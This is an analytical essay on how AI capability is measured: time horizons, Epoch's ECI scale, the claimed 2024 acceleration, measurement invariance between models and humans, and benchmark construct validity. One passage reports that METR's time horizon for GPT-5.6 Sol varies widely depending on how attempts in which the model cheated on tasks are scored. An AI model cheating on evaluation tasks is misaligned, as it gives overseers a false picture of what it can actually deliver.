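P is the chance that the AI model completes a task that takes people time t. The time horizon h is the task length at which this chance is 50%, and α is how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the two-parameter model again, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by AI model instead of by task.

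Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and α is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. It completes 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is 12 minutes.

Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to strange conclusions, even though minutes look like natural units. Minutes have a true zero, two hours is twice one hour whichever AI models are in the sample, and employers often pay for work by the hour. But according to Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

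The figures for Opus 4.6 are uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the upgrade is only about 40% as large as all the earlier gains combined. But any quantity that doubles every six months gains as much in the latest six months as in all the time before that. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from one minute to 293 minutes. That seems more reasonable, but a logarithmic scale has no true zero, so it loses one of the main advantages of minutes.

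Lewis thinks the exponential growth in AI models' horizons may come partly from how long people take on hard tasks. A task that is slightly too hard for someone can take them vastly longer. He would need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer quickly, but he doesn't conclude that the student is hundreds of times more able. Studies of test questions support this, often finding that the time people take grows exponentially with the gap between difficulty and ability. If so, steady gains in an AI model's ability would produce exponential gains in its horizon.

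The number of minutes also depends on who does the task. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its outside testers on tasks taken from METR's code. *WeirdML time horizons* bases its human times on a typical AI researcher working without AI help, whereas METR used experienced contractors and let them use language models on some tasks. If all the testers had been twice as fast, every horizon would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. If AI help sped up only the long tasks, it would compress the upper part of the scale and make progress look slower.

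A single logistic curve may not fit all of METR's tasks either, and a model's horizon can fall when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25%. The best-fitting curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

Longer time horizons also don't translate simply into productivity. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five hours over 2025 and early 2026. In METR's studies of software developers over roughly that period, the estimated effect of AI went from making them about 20% slower to making them about 20% faster, with many caveats.

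### From ECI to hours

Ho and colleagues used METR's horizons to make their own scale easier to interpret. They took the models for which METR had published a horizon, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of them, and tested it on the other 40%. The line explained 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). In minutes, it is

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the original scale. GPT-4, at 1.60, gets a predicted horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about 3 hours. The horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Epoch AI gives a rounder figure of 5 points.

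Most single benchmarks predicted the horizon less well. GPQA Diamond reached an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both scores. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizon worse than guessing the average would, although both it and METR's tasks involve software.

The conversion is too imprecise to compare similar models. The best models' ECI intervals in September 2026 were about 6 points wide, enough to change the predicted horizon by a factor of 2.5. It is also risky to apply the line to models much stronger than those it was fitted to. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* nevertheless uses a similar conversion for Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, reading their capability values off a published chart.

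A commenter on Lewis's essay is fairly sure that ECI and the time horizon measure the same thing in different units, so that linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. The straight line supports this, but it can't show that equal steps on either scale are equal gains in capability, because two scales with the same distortion would also produce one.

### Epoch's claim that its scale is linear

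Epoch AI writes that "the ECI scale is linear", so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI. It also says that a steeper trend in ECI indicates faster progress, which is true only if equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability.

A reader of Epoch AI's launch post makes the weaker argument that, if AI progress is linear, ECI is more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon, because ECI draws on more data and more varied tests. This is a good reason to expect less noise, but varied tests can still distort the results in the same way.

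One check is whether the intervals match people's impressions. Many people were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Yet the later step is possibly twice as large as the earlier one on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, and about 30 times as large in METR's horizons, measured in minutes. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller, or that sparse data make their estimates for early models unreliable. Lewis thinks the intervals are mostly products of the statistical model, so there was never much reason to expect them to match impressions. Impressions are also weak evidence, but Epoch itself explains its claim in terms of impressiveness.

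### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues' test for acceleration in AI progress is a practical test case for the dispute about intervals. They fitted two joined straight lines to the best models' capabilities over time and used a program to find where the slope changes, which was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the factor of 2 they had chosen as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

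Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar change in ECI, which rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, reports that METR's time horizon also accelerated by 40% in October 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

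Ho and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data in which capabilities improved at a constant rate. The method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the amount of noise and the period covered. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. Epoch AI also notes that the method looks for a single sudden break, while a real acceleration might be gradual.

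The slower pace before 2024 is also based on uncertain estimates. In the data behind Epoch's claim, GPT-4's ECI is 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. At 8 points a year, this interval spans more than two years of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It fits eight kinds of trend to four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2. It judges each trend mainly by how well it predicts the next six months of results from earlier ones. On the first three measures, the best trend used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. To check that it was not mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, Epoch repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day between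 releases, and its main conclusions held.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's rules, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools, differ from the conditions developers had recently trained models for. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. Epoch warns that the three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

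### Whether newer benchmarks stretch the scale

Lewis suspects that a change in the benchmarks explains at least part of the acceleration. In Epoch's data, he found that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that holds down extreme values.

Steeper benchmarks needn't distort ECI, because the equation gives each benchmark its own slope. But this correction is reliable only if the benchmarks' curves all have the same shape apart from their position and steepness. Lewis sees no good reason why chess puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks should share that shape. If the shape changes gradually as benchmarks get harder, the change can show up in the fitted scores as faster or slower progress.

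The mixture of abilities that the benchmarks measure may also have changed. Suppose models gain 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning, at constant rates. An index that is 80% knowledge and 20% reasoning rises by 7 points a year. If newer benchmarks reverse those weights, the index rises by 13 points a year, almost twice as fast, although neither ability is improving any faster. Many new benchmarks since 2024 have tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are what reasoning models are best at.

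Lewis thinks the same thing may have happened to METR's time horizon. Its easiest tasks, about a quarter of the total, are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. If one model gets each action right 95% of the time and another 99%, they differ by only 4 percentage points on a single action. On a project that needs 20 correct actions in a row, their chances of success are 36% and 82%. Longer tasks therefore separate the models much more sharply, and the trend bends upwards at about the point where the best models complete the short tasks and start completing the long ones.

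If Lewis is right, the time horizon doesn't provide independent support for the acceleration in ECI. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* finds that horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months. It notes that this might come from METR's choice of coding tasks, but cites the similar acceleration in ECI as reassurance. However, the two measures could agree because both began to rely on reasoning tasks at about the same time.

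Epoch's other measures loosely fit this explanation. WeirdML, which separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30–40% lower than the later ones. But Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might really be steeper, in which case the equation is correcting for this as intended. Or the older ones might look shallow only because most models in the data are recent and score near the top of them, where a slope is hard to estimate.

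Steeper slopes are therefore weak evidence of an error. The change in what the benchmarks cover seems the more serious problem, and Epoch gives a similar warning about programming and mathematics. Models probably started improving faster at those tasks in 2024. Whether general capability accelerated depends on how much of it those tasks represent, which better curve-fitting can't determine.

### How to test the objection

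One of Lewis's readers proposed testing his criticism by refitting ECI with several common link functions and checking whether the acceleration remains. Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison between the logistic curve and the clipped line, but they tested how well each curve fits the scores, not whether the trend still bends in 2024. The reader also suggested estimating each model's capability only from benchmarks older than the model, or letting a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after it.

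Lewis replied that he expects the acceleration to remain under a different link function and to shrink only slightly with older benchmarks. He wouldn't take that as proof that it is real, because every benchmark would still share one curve and the mixture of abilities could still have changed. But if the acceleration disappeared under another common curve, he would see that as much stronger evidence against it. The refit therefore tests Epoch's claim better than it tests his own.

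The simulations he proposes would test his own argument more severely. Researchers could simulate scores for models that improve at a constant rate, give the benchmarks slightly different curves, and measure how much the curves must differ before ECI appears to rise twice as fast. If small differences are enough, the evidence for acceleration is weak. If the differences must be much larger than any visible in real benchmark scores, they are unlikely to explain the apparent acceleration in 2024.

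## Whether a score means the same for different models, test set-ups and humans

Even on a scale with equal intervals, a comparison is misleading if the test works differently for the two test-takers. Suppose a mathematics question uses difficult English. A pupil who has recently learned English may get it wrong even though she knows as much mathematics as her classmates. The question measures mathematics for the whole class, but for her it also measures English.

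A test without such differences has measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues use the psychometrician Meredith's definition from 1993, which in simplified notation is

P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait)

The vertical bar means "given". Once we know a test-taker's level of the trait, knowing their group should not change which scores we expect. Two groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from the trait.

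To check whether a score means the same thing in different groups, researchers usually fit the linear model (score = constant + loading × trait + error) in each group and compare the results. Sometimes only the loadings match, which psychometricians call metric invariance. For example, if the loading is 10 in both groups but the constant is 50 in one and 58 in the other, a score of 66 means a trait level of 1.6 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. Scores can then be compared within each group but not between them.

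A single question can also favour one group, giving its members a better chance of answering correctly than equally able test-takers from another group. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning (DIF). ECI's errors run in opposite directions for Claude and Gemini models, which looks like the same problem at the level of whole benchmarks.

### A false gap between two equally able models

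Suppose models A and B both have an ability of 1 in the Rasch model, and a benchmark has 100 questions of difficulty 1. Both should score about 50%. But B's developer trained it on questions similar to 40 of them, so for B those 40 are as easy as questions of difficulty −1. B gets 88% of them right and 50% of the other 60, for a total of 65%. An analyst who assumes that each question is equally hard for both models will estimate B's ability at 1.63 and report a gap of 0.63 that doesn't exist.

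A check for DIF can detect a problem here, because a model with an ability of 1.63 should get about 65% in both parts of the test, but B gets 88% in one and 50% in the other. These results alone can't show which part is misleading, since B might have an ability of 3 and be unusually bad at the other 60 questions. To find out, the analyst needs some questions that are known to work the same way for both models, which test builders call anchors.

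If the developer had trained B on questions like all 100, B would score 88% throughout. Comparing questions within the benchmark could not then distinguish B from a model with an ability of 3.

### Training on the questions and training on the task

The best-known way training can distort a score is contamination, where test questions, often with their answers, end up in the training data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study a subtler influence, where developers add question-answering examples to the training data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. This can raise scores even if no test question leaks. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but scores become hard to compare when some developers do more of it than others.

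They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that take several steps. Then they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α max(0, log C − c) + δN

where r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computation used in training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so δ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

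To correct for differences in preparation, the researchers gave every model the same additional training before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference between them was small and not statistically significant.

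In a further experiment, the researchers used only older models and gave the extra training to one copy of each. The trained copies gained an advantage slightly larger than the one newer models actually have. When the researchers then trained both groups on the same material, the advantage disappeared, as it should if the correction works.

The researchers also looked at HellaSwag and at ARC Challenge, a set of school-level questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. Newer models had no visible advantage on either benchmark in its original format. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models scored higher than the older ones. Memorised questions probably can't explain this, because the content was the same in both formats. The newer models seem to be better at multiple-choice tests in general. A check for differential item functioning (DIF)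 within MMLU would miss this advantage, because it helps on every question.

How much of the advantage is false depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Few people care whether a model is good at choosing between four lettered options, so the gap on MMLU is probably mostly misleading. GSM8K is less clear, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach an older model some mathematics. In that case, the newer models really were better at mathematics before the correction, and the experiment shows that the older ones could catch up with little extra training. The study compares models trained with equal computation, so a newer model trained with far more may still be better.

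The correction is hard to apply to the best commercial models, since outside evaluators usually can't retrain them freely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that suitable training material may be expensive or unavailable, and that a developer may have proprietary material that nobody else can match.

SWE-bench Verified checks each model's code repairs by running test cases. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

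Together, these two faults can make equally skilled models score differently. If a test case accepts only repairs that closely resemble the original programmer's, a model that has memorized the original can pass while another model fails with a different repair that also works. Near the top of the benchmark, most of the remaining problems are ones that models often fail, so a lead of a few points there may reflect memorization more than skill.

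### One model in several set-ups

The "group" in the definition of invariance can also be the conditions under which a model takes a test. Models take many tests inside a harness, the software that presents the task, keeps notes for the model and carries out its actions. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model has in view.

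The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other harness comes closer to showing the most that Astra can do, so neither score is a mistake. But using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee invariance, because that harness may suit some developers' models better than others.

Evaluators could test whether a harness helps all models equally by running several models in several harnesses. If a new harness raises every model's odds of success by the same factor, it only makes the test easier, and the models keep their order. But if it raises model A from 60% to 65% and model B from 50% to 90%, which model is better depends on the harness. Two scores for Astra alone can't show which of these cases applies to ARC-AGI-3.

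The trait could belong to the model itself, as physical strength belongs to a person and not to her tools. However, a language model can't attempt an interactive puzzle without some software around it, so every score also depends on that software. The trait could instead belong to the whole system of model, tools and settings. Astra would then have a separate capability level for each set-up, and the phrase "Astra's capability" would be incomplete unless someone named the set-up.

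ECI uses a model's best score on each benchmark, so it can combine scores from settings that nobody would use together. The independent project that gave ECI four axes treats each reasoning setting as a separate test-taker instead. This fits the statistical model better but leaves fewer scores for estimating each capability.

A model's score also depends on how an evaluator presents the questions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* adapts three tests designed for people: Raven's matrices (visual pattern puzzles), a test of spatial working memory, and a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. The best models did well on basic text versions but struggled when the tests used images or became more complex. A model's score on the image version therefore depends on both its vision and its reasoning. Letting models use pattern hints or notes,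 as a person might, helped fairly consistently on card sorting but had limited benefit on the other two tests.

Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures presumably gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes the highest. If horizons double every 3.5 months, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take about 16 months. METR doesn't consider these figures robust.

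If the trait is the ability to do work an employer would accept, a cheating attempt has to count as a failure. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so this rule may underestimate what the model can do. The right choice depends on whether METR wants to measure what models can do or what they will actually deliver, and people often use "capability" for both.

### The case against giving human tests to AI

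Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using human tests to attribute human traits to AI models. If a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm showed 0, nobody would conclude that the robot had died. Similarly, they argue, an intelligence or personality test will produce a number for a language model, but the number need not mean what it means for a person.

Part of the argument is that test builders choose and score questions using answers from a particular group, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Even among people, a test for older teenagers would not suit young children. Language models are not part of the original group, so the loadings may be different for them.

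Sühr and colleagues also worry that the concept of personality may not apply to language models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and they developed the concept by studying beings with bodies and social lives. Sühr and colleagues don't claim to show that language models lack a personality, and they think nobody can prove it.

They also think that comparing average scores is too easy a test. In one sample, people's averages for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Many questionnaires ask about a trait in both directions and reverse the score for half the questions. A program that answers 4 to everything therefore gets 4 on half of them and 2 on the rest, and its average of 3 would look fairly typical of a person even though the program has no personality.

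*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in real models. On a 50-item personality questionnaire, the models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Their answers also did not reproduce the five factors that psychologists find in people. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar traits in the models, and that the models may not have these traits.

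Failing to find the human factors doesn't rule out others. Language models might differ in consistent ways that psychologists have no names for, but three models are too few to tell. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examines which dimensions emerge when a diverse set of models answers questionnaires made for people. It also cites earlier evidence that prompt wording or fine-tuning can shift questionnaire scores substantially. A dimension that depended on the exact wording would not be much like a personality trait.

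### Students and chatbots on the same exam

Tests of ability might work better than personality questionnaires because they have right answers. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues checked this for each question on two tests in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. They used a 22-question chemistry test taken by 931 school students, and the 40-question mathematical section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic took each test 20 times.

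For each question, the researchers fitted

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where P is the chance of a right answer and R is how many of the other questions the test-taker got right, which serves as a measure of ability. G is 0 for students and 1 for chatbots. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, students and chatbots with the same R have the same chance. A positive β₂ by itself would mean that the question favours chatbots at every level of ability, while β₃ allows the advantage to change with ability.

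The method flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam questions. Here are the average results for four of the flagged chemistry questions and for the whole test:

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 17: conservation of matter | 48% | 98% |
| 16: concentration after several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 6: representing a solution at the level of particles | 92% | 48% |
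| 15: gas volumes, with an unstated step | 78% | 37% |
| All 22 questions | 71% | 76% |

The totals are similar, but the strengths behind them are very different. Two chemistry experts found that chatbots did well on questions with wrong options designed to attract students with common misconceptions. One such question draws on students' tendency to assume that table salt is made of atoms rather than ions. The chatbots did worse when they had to interpret incomplete diagrams or subtle wording, or carry out long calculations. One question stated that the gas volumes had been measured under the same conditions, from which students had to infer that the volumes were proportional to the amounts of gas.

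To see how often the method raises false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. The method never flagged an entrance-exam question. On the chemistry test, the false alarms came mostly from questions that barely correlated with the rest of the test, including one of the ten flagged questions. But the random students were separate people, while the 120 sets of chatbot answers came from six chatbots, so the check can't show how much one chatbot's quirks, repeated 20 times, influenced the results.

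A simpler method disagreed with the first on all 20 flagged questions about whether the question favoured students or chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues conclude that the simpler method is noisier, but swapped labels seem a more likely explanation. On question 6, for example, the simpler method reported an advantage for the chatbots, even though they scored 44 percentage points lower than the students.

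The flagged questions don't by themselves show that the exams are unsuitable for chatbots. Zeinfeld and colleagues note that the differences may arise because the tests require several abilities, such as calculation and reading diagrams, and chatbots' relative strengths in these differ from students'. Newer chatbots may also have seen some questions in training, which would look like a chatbot advantage. In either case, the same total score does not simply mean that a chatbot and a student are equally good at chemistry.

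*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* compared 18 language models with people on multiple-choice questions about reading, American history and economics. The models' responses were most like people's in reading, but the correlations were not very strong overall. The paper therefore advises against trying out new test questions on language models instead of people.

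### People and models on one index

The project that gave ECI four axes also added people to the index, in nine groups ranging from the average person to committees of experts. In ECI's equation, a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles and do little better than guessing on the science questions of GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. People would need a higher capability than these models to fit the ARC-AGI scores and a lower one to fit the GPQA scores, so a single axis cannot fit both. In its one-axis version, the project left out eight benchmarks that people find easy.

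With four axes, people can be ahead of models on one and behind on another. The best models are above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, with a probability of 85–95%. The project's explanation is that these tests mostly reward wide knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, the best model scores 95%, experts 81%, and skilled people without the specialist training 22%, which is slightly below what guessing would give. On tests of long practical tasks, the best models were roughly level with skilled generalists in August 2026.

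The results for abstract puzzles are less certain. In six of the project's ten runs, the best models had probably passed the average person but not the experts. In the other four, they were below the average person. People also lead on older question-and-answer tests, but only over models from mid-2024 or earlier, because nobody has run the best current models on the benchmarks that mainly define this axis.

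The table of scores was only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. Without more assumptions, different runs of the same estimation produced different axes. The project therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every axis, and assumed that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. With these assumptions, four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one. But because the project assumed the ranking of experts above generalists, its results are not evidence for that ranking.

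Extra axes also don't guarantee that scores mean the same thing for people and models. The project gives each benchmark the same difficulty and four slopes for both, so it assumes each test draws on the same mixture of abilities in a person and a model. The chemistry exam suggests this assumption can fail, since a question that tests whether students hold a common misconception may test something else in a chatbot. Checking the assumption would require results from many individual people and models on the same questions, but the project has only a few scores for each group of people.

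### Whether human tests can still rank models

Even if all these objections are correct, researchers can still use human tests to compare AI models with each other. The test has to work the same way for each model, but it doesn't have to work that way for people. A vocabulary test could rank language models correctly even if they learn words quite differently from children.

Ilić and Gignac found a general factor in language models using tests matched to areas of human ability, which gives some support for comparing models with people. People's scores on different mental tests also correlate positively, at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. But the general factor in models may not be the same as the one in people. The factor in people might come from how their brains develop, and the one in models from how much data developers use. To say that a model is as intelligent as a person with an IQ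 of 120, a researcher would need to show that the tests have the same constants and loadings in both groups.

Ranking models requires less. Few questions should favour one family of models over another of equal ability, and the order should stay the same when evaluators reword or reformat the questions. The ranking should also predict how the models behave on other tasks. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jung and colleagues that checked this last requirement for human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The rankings from those tests did not adequately match the models' rankings on related tasks, so the tests did not meet even this lower standard. Tests of ability may do better, but their users would have to run the same check.

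## When a score supports a claim about a trait rather than a task

The questionnaires that Jung and colleagues examined were poor at ranking AI models by how they behave on related tasks, but the results may still accurately record how each model answers those questions. Whether a test is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences".

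A learner who gets 48 out of 50 questions right in a driving theory exam probably knows the rules of the road, but her score is poor evidence that she can brake safely on ice. The psychologist Samuel Messick built this idea into a general theory of validity in 1989, and Michael Kane later refined it. As Freiesleben explains in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), both ask whether evidence and background assumptions justify a particular interpretation or use of a score. Messick also considers the consequences of that use.

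Borsboom disagrees. He holds that a test is valid if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, whatever anyone concludes from them. This realist standard is hard to meet for AI. Freiesleben notes that researchers who study the inner workings of language models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Even a test that met Borsboom's standard wouldn't justify every use of its scores, since a perfect measure of mathematical reasoning could still be a poor guide to which model should prepare a company's accounts.

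### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose an AI model scores 90% on a benchmark of "mathematical reasoning". People might draw any of four conclusions, each going further beyond the score than the one before.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model solved 90% of these tasks | A correct answer key, fair scoring, and a record of the set-up and the number of attempts |
| It would solve about 90% of other tasks of the same kind | A definition of the kind, a representative sample, and results on new tasks that can't have leaked |
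| It has the ability the benchmark is named after | A definition of the ability, tasks that cover it, the expected correlations with other tests, and scores that stay the same under irrelevant changes |
| It will do mathematical work well in practice | Results from such work, or a proven link between the score and those results |

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, offer a procedure for deciding what evidence a claim needs. They first ask whether the claim is about a construct or about something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. They then ask whether the test measured what the claim is about. If it didn't, they ask whether the score predicts it directly or only through a construct.

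Their example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. A researcher who claims that it can also answer the textbook questions needs to show that olympiad scores predict textbook scores. Claiming that it reasons like a human expert requires much more evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

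A benchmark score can support a claim about a specific task even when it is weak evidence of a broader trait. Salaudeen and colleagues apply their procedure to GPQA, using only the evidence in the paper that introduced it. Experts wrote the questions and did much better on them than non-experts, which supports the claim that a high-scoring model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But the GPQA paper gives no evidence that the score predicts later performance elsewhere, and it doesn't clearly separate scientific reasoning from knowledge and memorisation, so a claim about general reasoning has little support.

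The claim about real work doesn't always depend on the claim about an ability. If olympiad scores reliably predict textbook scores, people can use them to make that prediction even if nobody agrees on what ability they reflect. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues, conversely, that an audit of how far benchmark results carry over doesn't supply the evidence needed to attribute a construct to a model.

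Evidence for each step of an argument may also fail to support the whole argument. Suppose a benchmark score correlates 0.7 with an ability, and the ability correlates 0.7 with results at work. If the ability is the only thing that connects them, the score correlates with results at work at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But if other influences also connect them, the correlation can lie anywhere between

0.49 − √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = −0.02 and 0.49 + √((1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)) = 1

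So the two correlations of 0.7 don't even guarantee that models with higher scores do better work on average. For example, training that raises test scores might also make models worse at long projects. To rule this out, researchers have to compare the scores with the work itself.

### Coverage, correlations, outcomes and stability

A test covers a construct if its tasks include all the important parts of that construct. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that results on such questions wouldn't predict how language models do with larger numbers, where they struggle. An AIME score may support a claim about competition problems but not one about arithmetic in general.

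Tests of the same construct should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should correlate less (discriminant validity). Zhu checked whether four of his twelve benchmarks, meant to represent paid professional work or software tool use, measure a separate "economic" ability. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another. When he removed the part of each score that release date could predict, parallel analysis still found only one factor. The scores therefore give no good grounds for a separate economic ability, although a small one could easily go undetected in a sample of 96 model configurations.

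Outcomes outside the test are the most direct evidence for a claim about real work. A language model may do well on medical exam questions and still be of little use in a hospital. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) proposes that each medical benchmark come with explicit claims, which hospitals would test using their own patient records. If the models with the best exam results also do best on real cases, the exam has predictive value.

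Finally, a score should be stable under changes unrelated to the construct. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem doesn't change the arithmetic, but Kearns cites several studies in which such changes, or simple paraphrases, shifted language models' scores drastically. If a model solves a problem about Sophie's apples but fails the same problem about Mehmet's, its first answer is weak evidence that it can do the arithmetic. Stability is only a minimum requirement, since a model may have learned a trick that works for any name but only for that type of problem.

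### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark builders provide evidence like this. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers narrowed them to 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an existing one.

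| What the articles reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Tasks chosen at least partly because the data were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results | 16.0% |

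Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. The 53.4% figure for construct validity is probably too high, because the reviewers also counted articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured what users want.

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything published after 2024.

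*When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, recommends measuring only the intended ability. For example, a model that is bad at writing JSON, a data format that many benchmarks require, could appear incapable of many other tasks. Evaluators can detect this by testing the formatting separately.

In their review, Bean and colleagues also examine GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but less clearly valid as a measure of logical reasoning. They note that models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions, which suggests that some had been trained on the original ones.

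### Defining the ability before testing it

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, attribute many problems of this kind to AI researchers often going straight from a vague concept to instruments without explicitly defining the concept. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The first level is the background concept, which includes everything people might mean by, say, mathematical reasoning. The second is an explicit definition that connects the concept to things researchers can observe. The third is the set of instruments, such as questions, answer keys and scoring rules, and the fourth is the resulting scores.

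Without a definition of the trait, people confuse disagreements about what the trait includes with disagreements about how well a benchmark measures it. The objection that a mathematics benchmark leaves out proofs is about the definition of mathematical ability, and a mathematician who knows nothing about AI can join that debate. A mistake in the answer key is a problem with the benchmark itself. A definition also helps researchers recognise correlations that shouldn't exist. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that results on some mathematics benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers appear in the training data, and no sensible definition of mathematical reasoning would include that frequency.

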